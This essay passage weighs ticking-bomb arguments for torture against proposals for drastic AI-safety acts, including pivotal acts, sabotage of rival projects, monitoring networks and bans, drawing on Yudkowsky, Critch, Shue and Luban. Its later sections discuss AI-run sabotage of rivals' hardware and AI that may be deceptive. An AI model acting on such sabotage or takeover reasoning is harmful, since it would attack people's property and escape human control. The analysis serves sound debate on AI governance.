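Each forecast gives a date, or a range of dates, for some level of ability, rather than a deadline like the one in Manhattan at noon. A catastrophe might follow that ability within weeks, after many years or never. An official considering a drastic act would also be relying on estimates that moved by more than a year between August and November. Even with Anthropic's cooperation and staff interviews, METR could not tell for sure how close the company was, and a rival government's spies are unlikely to do better. That is a serious problem for the idea that states should sabotage a project once it gets close to something decisive.

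The people with the shortest forecasts seem to me to draw the sensible conclusion. Lifland and colleagues call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A company can end a pause if the next report pushes the forecast dates later again.

### Eight conditions at 80% each

Suppose that an official has gone through Luban's list and is fairly confident of every item, at 80% each. If the conditions are independent, so that learning that one is true says nothing about the others, the chance that all eight hold is

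$$0.8^8 \approx 0.17$$

The official is probably right about each fact, but has about a one-in-six chance of being right about all of them. Ticking-bomb stories avoid this problem by setting every probability at 100%, so the combined probability is also 100%.

Independence is a strong assumption, though, and real conditions usually depend on one another. Suppose that everything the official believes came from one informant. There is a 75% chance that the informant is reliable, in which case each condition is 95% likely. There is a 25% chance that he isn't, and then each is only 35% likely. Each condition, considered alone, is still 80% likely. But the chance of all eight is now

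$$0.75 \times 0.95^8 + 0.25 \times 0.35^8 \approx 0.50$$

The conditions tend to be true or false together, so all eight are much more likely to hold than if they were independent. If they were perfectly correlated, the chance that all eight hold would be 80%. This correlation helps the defender of the drastic act, but it also means that one informant's lie can make the defender wrong about all eight at once.

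Multiplying probabilities can make an argument look weaker than it is. In August 2015, Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. Silver should have raised the later probabilities, because a candidate who gets through the early stages has shown that he is stronger than people thought. Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy, and it can make nearly anything look improbable if you divide it into enough stages.

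The 17% holds even without independence if each 80% is the probability of a condition given that the earlier ones are met. For example, the official would estimate how likely the captive is to know where the bomb is, given that there is a bomb and that he is the right man.

Some conditions also make others less likely, so the chance that all of them hold is lower than the product of their separate probabilities. A captive who won't talk without torture is more stubborn than average, so he is also more likely to hold out under torture, or to lie. In the AI scenarios, the same evidence can support one condition and undermine another. Faster AI research makes the danger look nearer and leaves less time for alternatives, so those two conditions both become more likely. But if progress is easy, several projects are probably close behind the leader, so stopping the leader is less likely to help.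 The problem is worst for the pivotal act, which needs an AI strong enough to disable every rival and safe enough to obey. Yudkowsky himself argues that the stronger an AI is, the harder it is to make safe.

So nobody can work out the probability that all the conditions hold just by counting them. Someone who proposes a drastic act should state how probable they think each condition is and which conditions depend on the same source.

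### "The stakes are so high that a small chance suffices"

A defender can accept the 17% figure and still hold their position. If the alternative is human extinction, a one-in-six chance of preventing it seems worth almost anything, and so does a one-in-a-thousand chance. This is Krauthammer's "slightest belief" argument with higher stakes.

The reply assumes that an act that fails leaves the danger where it was. Sometimes that is true. But a failed attack on an AI project could also make other governments and companies hurry, or make them hide what they are doing, and then the catastrophe is more likely than it was before. Call the chance that the act works $s$. If it works, it lowers the probability of catastrophe by $g$, and if it fails, it raises that probability by $h$. On average, the act lowers the risk only when

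$$s \times g > (1-s) \times h$$

Suppose that success would cut the risk by eight percentage points, so $g = 0.08$, and that failure would add one, so $h = 0.01$. These numbers are invented, and they favor the act, since success helps eight times as much as failure hurts.

- If $s = 0.1$, the expected reduction is $0.1 \times 0.08 = 0.008$ and the expected increase is $0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.009$. The act makes the catastrophe slightly more likely.
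- If $s = 0.2$, the expected reduction is 0.016 and the expected increase is 0.008. The act makes the catastrophe less likely.

The break-even point is $s = h/(g+h)$, which is about 11% here.

The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the direction of this inequality. Whether the disaster would kill a million people or eight billion, you multiply both sides by the same number. When an act raises the probability of catastrophe, higher stakes make the act worse. So "but everyone will die" can't justify the act, because the act makes that outcome more likely.

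High stakes do matter when the harms are of other kinds. Torture harms a prisoner, an airstrike kills the people in the building, and a shutdown costs money. Those harms stay the same size however large the catastrophe is, so a large enough catastrophe will outweigh them. Krauthammer's argument works for harms of this kind. It feels strong because the listener is weighing one man's pain against a city, and nobody has suggested that hurting him might set off the bomb.

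Acts that are unlikely to succeed do especially badly under this test, because even a small added risk from failure can outweigh their expected benefit. With $g = 0.08$ and a 1% chance of success, an act raises the risk on balance if failure adds more than about 0.0008, or 0.08 percentage points.

The two calculations can be combined by treating the 17% as the chance that a drastic act works. With $h = 0.01$, the break-even point is 11%, so the act passes the test. If failure adds two percentage points instead of one, the break-even point rises to 20% and the act fails. Nobody can estimate $g$ or $h$ to within a percentage point, so in cases like this an official can't use the arithmetic to determine whether the act would help. The arithmetic only shows that the answer depends on quantities that the ticking-bomb story leaves out.

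*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, a LessWrong essay about violence by private individuals, gives many reasons to think that $h$ is above zero. Any serious agreement about AI would require the United States and China to cooperate, and the essay predicts that China would stop talking to a movement associated with violence. Frightened company leaders might speed up development in the hope of reaching safety first. Companies could cite security as a reason to cancel outside audits and classify their research, and employees with doubts could become suspects. The essay also argues that violence could make things worse even if they already seem hopeless, because a rise in the chance of extinction from 98% to 99% would be an enormous loss.

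The essay doesn't put numbers on any of these effects, and some of them are guesses. One commenter replied that violent environmental groups don't seem to have had much impact on mainstream climate activism. That may be true, and it would lower the estimate of $h$, but not to zero, because the worry about frightened companies and governments doesn't depend on whether the public can tell two groups of activists apart.

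If $h$ is close to zero, the high-stakes reply stands. A small chance of preventing a catastrophe is then worth a great deal, even if the act will probably fail. Many measures have an $h$ close to zero. Funding safety research, letting inspectors into a data centre or suspending a training run for a month could all turn out to be pointless, but it is hard to see how they would make extinction much more likely. A pause might help a less careful rival, so even there $h$ isn't exactly zero. Anyone moved by the size of the stakes has a good reason to try many of these measures.

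The pivotal act is at the other extreme. If the group's AI turns out to be unsafe, the group has released the thing it was afraid of. Take the worst case, where success ends the danger completely and failure is the catastrophe. If the risk without the act is $p$, then $g = p$ and $h = 1 - p$, and the inequality reduces to

$$s > 1 - p$$

The act helps only if its chance of working is greater than the chance that the world would come through without it. The median researcher in the AI Impacts survey puts $p$ at 10%, so by that estimate the group would need to be more than 90% sure that the act would work. For someone who puts $p$ at 98%, a 3% chance is enough. Two people could agree on exactly what the group's AI can do and still disagree about whether to use it. The case for the pivotal act depends on the danger being nearly certain, and most of the field doesn't think it is.

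### Can anything short of a universal ban work?

Yudkowsky puts $p$ very high, so critics often ask why he doesn't endorse violence by individuals. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he answers that such violence couldn't prevent the extinction he predicts. On his view it would achieve nothing that could be weighed against the wrong. He asks how certain you would have to be that your child has terminal cancer before you started killing puppies. Your certainty makes no difference, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. In the notation above, $s$ is about zero however high $p$ is.

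His reason is that superintelligence would be dangerous everywhere, wherever it was built. If a product harms only customers who know the risks, he would usually leave the decision to them and the company. If it harms bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, cities and countries can make their own rules. But a superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people on the other side of the planet, so a ban everywhere except Iceland protects nobody. He contrasts this with ordinary campaigns, where partial success helps. Preventing one coal-fired power station leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air, but shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the victims. Everyone would still die "after slightly more time", and the delay would be shorter than 5% because research doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of people doing it.

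On this account, law could do what individuals can't, because states can apply the same rule to everyone and keep applying it. His example is nuclear weapons, a hard case that went fairly well. The United States and the Soviet Union hated each other but cooperated on limiting the spread of the bomb, and far fewer countries have it than pessimists in the 1940s and 1950s predicted. Some of them thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from getting it.

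The argument against individual violence rests on the premise that any one company or researcher is replaceable. Yudkowsky says that if Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, decided to shut it down, Google would fire him and replace him. If Google itself gave up AI research, its researchers would go to other companies. If a government ruined one company, the others would buy its chips.

Some events in the autumn of 2026 fit this. After a series of hacking incidents involving AI agents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown. OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, according to The Indian Express. By Thanksgiving OpenAI had released two new models, and Google's Gemini Neon was getting what the blogger thezvi, in *AI #196*, called remarkably positive feedback. Supporting a slowdown evidently doesn't commit a company to stop releasing models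 while its rivals continue. But this is only indirect evidence about replaceability, because none of the leading companies left the race, so nobody has seen how quickly the others would fill the gap.

There is also some evidence that the companies are not interchangeable in the short run. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained the redactions in METR's report partly by saying that the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If he is right, Anthropic knows something that its competitors don't, and the field would be slower for a while without Anthropic. McCandlish has a commercial interest in thinking so, and he said that the information was commercially sensitive. His explanation also implies that others could use the roadmap once they had it. Lifland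 and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher soon after an American company trained one.

The premise is too strong as Yudkowsky states it, but about right over a longer period. If a leading company stopped, the frontier would probably be delayed by some months, after which somebody else would reach the same point.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argues that if Google's lab closed while it was in the lead, the world might gain months in which to pass global legislation or make progress on AI safety, and local successes could add up and encourage other places to follow. Yudkowsky treats that delay as worthless when he calls it "slightly more time." This is hard to reconcile with his call for the great powers to negotiate a treaty, since negotiations take time. If a treaty is the only way out, as he thinks, a few extra months to reach one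 are quite valuable.

This weakens his claim that partial measures achieve nothing, and it is a good argument for a company pausing by itself or a country legislating early, but not for violence. As another commenter points out, some local efforts make a coalition for global action easier to build, while others, including political violence, make it harder. The months gained would be worth having only if governments used them to agree on something, and an attack would make that agreement less likely. In the inequality, the replaceability premise kept $g$ near zero. Without that premise, the case against violence has to rest on $h$.

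The evidence on the size of $h$ favours Yudkowsky, though less heavily than he suggests. He says statistics show that nonviolent movements are more successful, but he doesn't cite them. A commenter who had reviewed the research on protests was 80% confident that violent ones don't work and 90% confident that peaceful ones do, but only 40% confident that violent ones backfire. He also said that the studies are too coarse to show what happens when a mostly peaceful movement has a violent fringe. Others objected that successful violent movements tend to rewrite their own history, and that few academics would want to publish a finding that violence works. Yudkowsky's argument needs only a modest version of his claim, because when an act has little chance of doing any good, a small chance that it backfires is enough to make it harmful.

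The lawful alternative has to meet the same conditions, and its weak point is the nuclear precedent. The spread of nuclear weapons slowed but didn't stop, and Yudkowsky's own example of a country that might defy his treaty is North Korea, which got the bomb anyway. The world has survived a few extra nuclear powers, but on his premises it would not survive even one superintelligence, so a ban on AI would have to work better than the ban on spreading nuclear weapons did. He might reply that illegal data centres would cost billions of dollars and need chips that few factories can make. That would help, but the reply depends on how well inspectors could do their job, which someone would still have to defend.

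Another reader of the essay, who lives in Russia, questioned whether law always makes force avoidable. He wrote that the state there designs some laws so that everyone breaks them, and then punishes whomever it likes. A treaty enforced by governments like that could be universal but unpredictable, and the people living under it could not know that obeying the rules would keep them safe.

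## Can a drastic act be prepared for one use only?

Shue objects that the ticking-bomb scenario leaves out the institution that torture requires. Without one, an official could be right about every item on Luban's list and still have nobody able to carry out the torture.

### What a competent torturer needs

The torturer has to cause enough pain to make the captive talk, but not so much that he faints or forgets the address. He also has to spot a lie quickly, because a false address would use up the time that is left. Shue and the social psychologist Jean Maria Arrigo both argue that this takes an organization. Put together, the steps go roughly like this:

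1. Someone has to teach the torturer, and the teacher has to have learned by torturing people.
2. Someone has to find out which methods produce true answers, by trying them and keeping records. Groups that expect the police to capture their members will train them to resist, so this research never finishes.
3. Doctors have to judge how much a prisoner can stand, and revive him if the torturer gets it wrong.
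4. Ministers or government lawyers have to promise all these people that nobody will prosecute them, since few would take the job otherwise.

At this point the state has paid staff, secret research, complicit doctors and a standing legal exemption, though it has not yet caught a terrorist.

Arrigo examines the practical side of this question in *A utilitarian argument against torture interrogation of terrorists* (2004). She sets aside arguments from rights and virtue, because she thinks they don't persuade officials who weigh costs and benefits, and asks how an official American programme would work. Her sources include criminology, organizational theory, the historical record and her own interviews with military professionals. Any such programme needs a causal model of how torture produces truth, and she examines three. In the first, the prisoner tells the truth to escape pain, as an animal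 would flee it. In the second, exhaustion and confusion leave him unable to keep up a lie. In the third, interrogators torture many people and analysts piece together fragments of what they say.

Only the first model is useful with an hour left, and it relies most on medical skill. Wearing a prisoner down takes days. Piecing together fragments of information requires many prisoners, most of whom know little, so a state that adopts this model is no longer dealing with a single guilty captive. Arrigo concludes that even a precisely controlled programme would damage medicine, biomedical research, the police, the courts and the armed forces.

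The CIA's programme followed much of this course. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2014 report, the agency relied on two psychologists who had worked at an Air Force school that trains soldiers to resist interrogation. Neither had ever been an interrogator. Justice Department lawyers approved a list of methods in August 2002 for use on one prisoner, Abu Zubaydah. The psychologists later formed a company, which received $81 million before the CIA ended its contract in 2009. By then the agency had held at least 119 people and used its harsh methods on at least 39 of them.

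A defender could answer that torture takes little skill, since a frightened man will talk to anyone with a pistol. Colonel West got names out of Hamoodi that way, but they produced nothing useful. If torture is easy in this sense, the institution may be unnecessary, but there is also no reason to be confident that the answers will be true.

The justification also tends to widen. Human Rights Watch asks why only the victims of an imminent attack deserve protection by torture, and not the victims of an attack next week or next year. It calls the ticking bomb "a dangerously expansive metaphor" that can cover anyone who might know something about a future attack. Krauthammer, for example, extends his exception to "slow-fuse" prisoners within a single essay. A trained staff adds to the pressure to widen the justification, because the staff are there every day and ticking bombs are rare.

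### Permission beforehand, forgiveness afterwards

Dershowitz thinks a judge could keep the exception within its proper limits. The columnist John Kavanaugh (2006) notes that Dershowitz devoted a chapter of *Why Terrorism Works* to the torture warrant. His best-known example of what a judge might authorize is a sterilized needle under the fingernails. A warrant would do some good, because it would leave a written record with an official's name on it and give somebody outside the police the chance to refuse.

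The judge, though, would hear only from the police and would have only minutes to decide. If she refused and the bomb went off, she would be blamed publicly, whereas if she approved and the prisoner turned out to know nothing, he would be in no position to complain. She would also be deciding only whether to use the torturer. By the time the police reached her, he would already have been trained, and someone would already have worked out where the needle goes. *Torture Interrogation of Terrorists*, which draws on both consequentialist and rights-based ethics to build a "theory of exceptions", has a similar gap, because its conditions on using torture, however strict, don't limit the preparations for it.

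The law professor Oren Gross would keep the ban on torture absolute. If an official thinks that only torture can prevent a catastrophe, he may break the law, but he must then admit it in public. The public decides afterwards whether to ratify what he did, for instance through a prosecutor who declines to charge him, a jury that acquits him or a pardon. He can't know in advance what the public will decide, so he has a reason to act only when he is very sure. In 1978 Shue similarly wanted torture to stay illegal so that a torturer would have to defend himself in court. *The ticking bomb problem* (2004), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, is stricter and argues that a torturer who believed the emergency justified him should turn himself in at once and plead guilty, because a situation grave enough for torture is grave enough to lose one's job and go to prison for.

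Ratification is the better of the two ideas because it creates no office for approving torture, but that advantage may not last. In 1999 Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the security service had no authority to use physical pressure, but that an interrogator who used it in a real emergency might plead necessity if prosecuted. Within weeks the attorney general published guidelines on when he would consider not prosecuting. Officials could read them before an interrogation, so a defense meant for use after the fact began to work like advance permission.

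Shue's later argument raises a different problem for Gross. An official who breaks the law once, in good faith and on his own, is an amateur, and an amateur is unlikely to get the truth in an hour. If he is competent, he learned somewhere, and the state had broken its own ban many times before he did. Gross's torturer can therefore be rare or skilled, but not both. Dershowitz can have a skilled torturer, but then he has to explain what that person does between emergencies.

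### A team that could stop every rival

Anyone who wants an AI company to stop all its competitors in a single act has to answer the same question about preparation. When Critch criticized the argument for pivotal acts in 2022, he asked readers to imagine running an institution that intended to do this, or to find somebody who would. He counted as force hacking into competitors' systems to destroy their data, and sending out tiny robots to find and wreck AI chips without directly hurting anyone. He also included flooding the media with AI-written campaigns to get competitors shut down by legal means, and showing what the company could do and telling the others to stop "or else".

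All of this takes years to prepare. The company has to know what hardware its rivals own and where they keep it, which changes every few months. To hack a rival during the emergency, it usually has to have broken in earlier and kept its access undetected, so the sabotage team commits its first offences long before the emergency. The preparation also has to start before the company has AGI, because Yudkowsky estimates that its lead would last only about two years.

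The AI version might escape Shue's objection in one respect. A torturer's skill is useful only for torture, whereas an AGI that could disable every rival would have acquired most of the necessary skills for ordinary commercial reasons. A company might therefore have the capability without ever having hired a saboteur. But unless it was willing to trust an untested system with such a dangerous task, someone would still have to prepare by choosing targets, testing the plan and checking that the AI would stop when it had finished. The AI would also still exist afterward, so the company could use it again.

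Critch objects mostly to how intending such an act affects people before it happens. A company with such a plan has to hire staff who will work on it or at least tolerate it. He expects them to distrust everyone outside the company, and other institutions to notice and stop cooperating. He also expects distrust inside the company as it grows, because people no longer all know one another, some leave for other institutions, and a newcomer who questions the plan starts to look like someone who might betray it. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he adds that a chief executive has reason to worry about employees who are willing to violate other people's property for the greater good, because they may one day form their own idea of the greater good and leave with the AI on a thumb drive.

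A team that has spent years building a powerful capability will also feel pressure to use it. The team will want the work to have been worth it, and will worry that competitors are about to shut the team down or learn to defend themselves. Critch expects this to make rash action hard to prevent. The torture programme faced a similar pressure because it had idle staff who needed prisoners, but an AI team would also believe it had limited time to act.

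The remaining objections concern the rivals. If they believe the winner will shut everyone else down, they take more risks to win, because losing would leave them no say over the future and no chance to try their own approach to safety. They may also fear for their lives, since an operation against their hardware could go wrong and hurt them. Even if everyone's motives were good, the operation would be frightening, because the AI carrying it out might be deceptive or have aims its makers had failed to detect.

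Critch had no case to study when he made these predictions, because he didn't think such an organization existed. The predictions about rivals depend on the plan becoming known, and a company might hope to keep it secret. But he expects it to leak, partly through staff turnover. A company that took secrecy seriously would also have to confine the plan to a few people whom nobody could check, which would make its internal problems worse even as it eased fears outside for a time.

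### Who else could do it

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways of destroying hardware quickly in an emergency, such as devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse (a burst of energy that ruins electronics) without a nuclear explosion. People could use them against an AI that had escaped onto the internet, or against a country that was building AGI recklessly. He prefers these devices to bombs, which hurt whoever is nearby. But he opposes AI developers being the ones who plan and build such tools.

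He thinks the argument for pivotal acts wrongly assumes that the company has to do everything itself. The company could start winning over outsiders long before it has AGI, because it will probably have other surprising capabilities to show them before that. It would still contribute advice and technology, but it would not have to force a solution on the world at the last minute.

*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* proposes an alternative to a single drastic act. Critch agrees that humanity may need a large change of course, but questions whether one agent has to bring it about. His example is an "AI immune system" that makes the internet far more secure and uses a network of pulse emitters to shut down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. The system would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everybody, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each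 designed, built or installed parts of it under their own authority. Critch doesn't claim that the process will succeed, but he thinks it is safer because it changes the world piece by piece, and in some ways easier because it doesn't alarm everyone or require a laboratory full of people who think like villains.

Yudkowsky replied under the post that the example only sounded gentler because it was vaguer. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" precisely to be frank about how frightening any such plan is. This is a fair criticism of the example, since a network of emitters is just as coercive for a country that never agreed to it, however many institutions help build it. It is a weaker criticism of the general idea, because a pivotal process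 could consist of treaties, inspections and licences, most of which don't involve destroying anyone's electronics.

Another commenter, whose outlook is close to MIRI's, made the strongest reply. He distinguishes a project that is unlikely to *cause* a disaster from one that is unlikely to be *followed by* one. His example is the US Food and Drug Administration, which held up COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic. This reduced the harm from bad tests, but he thinks the lack of testing did far more harm. He expects an AGI to destroy the world within a few years of some group learning how to build one, unless somebody prevents it. He also expects careful projects to be slower than careless ones even without extra steps. Slowing a careful project at that stage with any step that isn't essential to making the AI safe therefore "seems like suicide" to him. He adds that each extra layer and participant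 makes a plan harder to check for flaws and gives it another place to fail.

He would welcome any sensible, non-adversarial way to slow the whole field down now, and he wants people to spend years discussing pivotal acts openly, because he fears a project that rushes into one at the last minute. He would rather use the AI to make digital copies of human thinkers, one of Arbital's candidates for a pivotal act, than to melt GPUs. The copies would watch the world's AI projects and intervene locally. He worries about the stigma that Critch's posts could attach to the subject. Even if there were only a 10% chance that humanity would need a pivotal act, making the subject unmentionable would leave it unprepared in that case. A participant who disagreed with him put the chance at 2–5% and said that people on LessWrong look down on the gentler proposals instead.

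Much of this disagreement is about timing. The argument against extra steps is good for the months in which a careful project has a working AGI and an unsafe rival is close behind. Critch's process would begin years earlier. If governments had inspections and a shutdown procedure in place by the time the rival was close, the project wouldn't have to wait for a committee, but it would if they had only begun to take an interest. Both sides therefore need an estimate of how fast governments respond to a convincing demonstration, and neither gives one. Those who want long preparation also concede part of Shue's point, since they accept that nobody should improvise the act. Preparation is mild when it consists of open discussion, but not when it includes a team with access to its rivals' networks.

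### Would one act be enough?

Suppose the plan works and every AI chip in the world melts. The factories would still be there. If the world's stock of AI chips had been doubling every year, the factories made half of that stock in the past year. They would replace all of it in two years at last year's pace, or in one if output kept doubling. The faster the industry had been growing, the sooner it would replace the lost chips.

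To get more delay than that, the group would also have to destroy the chip factories, then the firms that build machines for the factories, and then stop people from rebuilding them. Each step would add years, but it would also turn one operation into a campaign, and after the first strike every government would be trying to protect what was left.

Stuxnet is probably the nearest real precedent. This computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin themselves to pieces. *The New York Times* reported in 2011 that Israel had tested it on similar centrifuges of its own. It seems to have wrecked about a thousand, and Iran replaced them within months. The worm also spread to computers in other countries, where security researchers found it in 2010 and published how it worked. Sabotage may well have delayed Iran's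 programme, and a delay can be worth having, but in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Natanz, this time with weapons that included bunker-busting bombs.

A ban that began with a single act would need enforcing permanently, or at least until somebody found a way to make AGI safe. Some comments under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* discuss what that would involve. Humans couldn't watch all the world's computers, so other computers would have to do most of the monitoring, looking for signs of something that nobody yet knows how to detect. One commenter suspected that any such system could be hacked, because it would take in data from unsafe machines and need constant updates. Another, who evidently knows hardware security, pointed out that people can build effectively unhackable systems, using special-purpose chips with unchangeable code and very few outside connections.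 But a detector that needs constant updates can't be built that way.

The same person asked about false alarms. He thought non-nuclear pulse weapons still rely on explosives, so a network of "emitters" would in practice be a network of missiles, and a false alarm would launch one. He also asked whether a system based in the United States would fire into China or Russia if the suspicious machine were there.

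The arithmetic is discouraging. Imagine a system that checks 10,000 data centres once a day and wrongly raises the alarm only once in a million checks. It makes 3.65 million checks a year, so it will launch three or four attacks on innocent data centres every year. Someone can add a human who reviews each alarm, and should, but that person then needs colleagues, working hours, rules and somebody to answer to. Now take the opposite error, and suppose that each year there is a 2% chance that an illegal project slips through. The chance that the ban holds for 30 years is

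$$0.98^{30} \approx 0.55$$

Raising that to 95% requires cutting the yearly chance of a failure to about 0.17%. These figures are invented, but the chance of avoiding failure shrinks over time whenever the yearly chance of failure is above zero. A good argument for the ban therefore needs an end date for the ban, or at least an event that would end it.

The group that carried out the act might also keep developing AI. In the title of a post listed on LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts* page, Thomas Cederborg warns that shutting down all competing projects may not buy much time, because of "internal time pressure". That pressure could come from the winning company's staff, investors and government, who would all have reasons to want it to go further once it owned the only advanced AI in the world.

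### Fire brigades and weapons inspectors

Preparing for rare emergencies does not always lead to abuse, so the argument cannot apply to every standing capability. Fire brigades prepare all year for fires that most buildings never have. The International Atomic Energy Agency trains inspectors to look for secret nuclear programmes, which few countries have ever had. Neither has turned into anything like the CIA's detention programme.

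Firefighters can practise without hurting people by burning down buildings put up for the purpose. Torturers can practise this way only to a limited extent. The Air Force school from which the CIA borrowed its psychologists did try interrogation methods on American servicemen, but those men were volunteers who knew that it would stop, and most of them had nothing to hide. Practising on them would teach an interrogator how to cause distress, but very little about how to tell whether a real prisoner was telling the truth.

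Shutting down an AI system is much more like firefighting. A company can cut the power to its own data centre on an ordinary day, time how long it takes and find out what broke. A government can run the same exercise with companies that agree to it, and nobody becomes a worse person by taking part. The comparison is weaker when the machines belong to somebody else. Israel could test Stuxnet on its own centrifuges because it had the same model, but a rival's defences are different and secret, so a complete rehearsal would mean actually attacking them.

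Harmless practice is only part of the explanation, because a secret police force could also practise harmlessly on its own computers. Fire brigades and nuclear inspectors also work in the open. Everyone knows they exist and roughly what they may do, a statute or treaty grants and limits their powers, and outsiders check the results. Nuclear inspectors report to a board of member states and can't destroy anything, and a country that thinks they are wrong can say so and show its evidence. The CIA's programme was secret, its legal permission came from memos the public couldn't read, and officials misled some of the people responsible for overseeing it.

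Publicity, a legal mandate and outside review help a great deal, but they don't guarantee that an emergency power will be used only in emergencies. American police forces created SWAT teams, their heavily armed special units, mainly for hostage-takings, sniper attacks and similar crises. The American Civil Liberties Union studied more than 800 SWAT deployments for its 2014 report *War Comes Home* and found that only about 7% were for hostage, barricade or active-shooter cases. Nearly four in five were to carry out search warrants, mostly for drugs. The public knew about these teams, the law allowed them, and judges had signed the warrants, but nobody regularly counted how often the police used them, and for what. Dershowitz's proposal has the same weakness, since a judge who sees one request at a time can't tell how many have been made overall.

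An AI shutdown authority could be designed to publish every use of its powers and every false alarm, lose its mandate unless a legislature renewed it, and leave the decision to act to someone other than the people who run the equipment. Critch's emergency capability could meet these conditions if governments held it, and so could the treaty that Yudkowsky wants, with its supervised data centres and announced penalties. A company's plan to disable its rivals would have trouble meeting any of them, and so would the hidden sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend to states. A government can still bomb an illegal data centre after announcing that it will, but if it publishes the flaw through which it means to corrupt a rival's training run, the rival will fix the flaw.

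## What does the scenario assume about the person who decides?

The ticking-bomb story assumes that the official who decides is not frightened, ambitious or wrong. Shue remarked that its torturers are "wise, self-restrained angels". They pick the right man, hurt him only as much as they must, and stop when he tells them where the bomb is. Published mandates and counts of false alarms protect people from officials who fall short of this.

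This idealization is easy to miss because listeners usually imagine themselves as the person who decides. The standard wording is that *you* have custody of the man who planted the bomb, and few people picture themselves as an interrogator who panics or has started to enjoy torture.

### The kindly torturer

Luban (2005) argues in *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb* that the story's flattering portrait of the torturer appeals most to people who hate torture. He lists five reasons rulers have tortured people: to enjoy a victory, to terrorize a population, to punish, to extract confessions and to gather intelligence. Liberals, by which he means anyone on the left or right who believes in limited government and individual rights, associate the first four with tyranny. But they share the aim of preventing an attack, so torture for intelligence lets them imagine "kindly torturers" who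 abhor what they are doing. In the ticking-bomb story the torturer becomes a conscientious public servant, as heroic as the New York firefighters of 2001, and someone who believes cruelty is the worst vice can approve of him without feeling cruel.

Luban's main objection to this portrait is that organizations divide their work. The story assumes that the person who agonizes over the decision also inflicts the pain. In a real agency, someone well up the chain of command decides whether a prisoner is a ticking-bomb case, and an interrogator who has been told very little inflicts the pain. Superiors often prefer not to know the details. At Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused detainees, intelligence officers told guards to make sure that a prisoner had a bad night and left them to work out what that meant. The person with scruples about the decision was not there, and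 the guards knew only that the usual rules had lapsed.

Scruples also wear off. Many of the torturers in Argentina's "Dirty War" of the 1970s had qualms until their priests reassured them. By the end, young officers were betting on who could kidnap the prettiest girl to rape and torture. Argentina was a dictatorship, so the example may be weaker evidence about democracies, but Luban also cites Israel, where he says interrogators who were allowed to use milder methods ended up using them on two-thirds of their Palestinian captives.

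A company that carried out a pivotal act would separate deciding from acting even more sharply. Its founders might have agonized for years over whether to disable their rivals' hardware, but the AI would do the disabling, and nobody would know for certain whether it had any scruples.

Television did a lot to spread the flattering version of the person who decides. In the series *24*, the hero, Jack Bauer, regularly tortures suspects under time pressure. Jane Mayer reported in *The New Yorker* in 2007 that Brigadier General Patrick Finnegan, the dean of the US Military Academy at West Point, had flown to California in November 2006 to meet the show's makers. He went with experienced interrogators from the army and the FBI, and he wanted the writers to show torture going wrong. Finnegan taught cadets the law of war, and he had found it harder to convince them that they must obey it when they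 had watched Bauer break it and save the country.

One of the interrogators, Tony Lagouranis, said that soldiers in Iraq had watched the series and then tried what they had seen. This anecdote can't show how much abuse the series caused. Finnegan's complaint is more interesting, because his cadets seem to have treated Bauer's successes as evidence. Bauer is right about his suspects because the writers made him right. At a 2007 conference of judges in Ottawa, even the Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia asked, "Are you going to convict Jack Bauer?" and defended him by pointing to the lives he had saved in Los Angeles.

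### Changing the people in the story

Luban suspects that anger at the captive drives part of the verdict. To test this, he suggests making the tortured person innocent and keeping the rest of the story the same. His 2005 essay gives two such cases. In one, the authorities think that one of fifty prisoners at Guantánamo knows where Osama bin Laden is, but they don't know which one, so they would have to torture forty-nine people who have no information. In the other, the suspect won't talk under torture but might if he saw the interrogators torture his child. If someone approves of the original torture but balks at these cases, their approval didn't depend only on the number of lives saved.

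Besides anger, another possible explanation is liability. Many philosophers, including McMahan, think that a person who culpably creates a deadly threat becomes liable to the harm needed to stop it, as an attacker does in self-defence. On that view it is reasonable to treat the bomber differently from his child. But a defender who says this gives up Krauthammer's calculus, which ignores who is being hurt. The defender also needs to know that the captive is guilty, which he can't infer from the size of the bomb.

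The same change works on an airstrike against an illegal data centre. Instead of picturing the building as a reckless billionaire's property, we can picture a night shift inside and a hospital's records on some of the servers. Yudkowsky would presumably still support the strike, and would be consistent in doing so, since he thinks that everyone, including the night shift, will die otherwise. Someone who becomes less enthusiastic without the billionaire was drawn to the strike at least partly because he was its target.

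Another variation changes the person who acts. Luban asks whether Japan would have been justified in torturing American prisoners during the Second World War on the chance of learning how to shoot down the *Enola Gay*, the aircraft that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Tens of thousands of civilians were in danger, and he uses the example to show how far the reasoning extends once any useful intelligence can justify torture. The example also challenges American listeners, because the conscientious public servant is now a Japanese interrogator.

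In the AI version of the scenario, a company in California, staffed by people who have worried about AI for years, builds the first AGI. They test it, conclude that it will follow instructions, and use it to destroy every rival's chips before anyone builds an unsafe AGI. The same scenario could be set at a company in Hangzhou or a government ministry in Beijing, where the staff are just as worried and sincere and have run the same tests with the same results. They would then destroy every AI chip in the United States.

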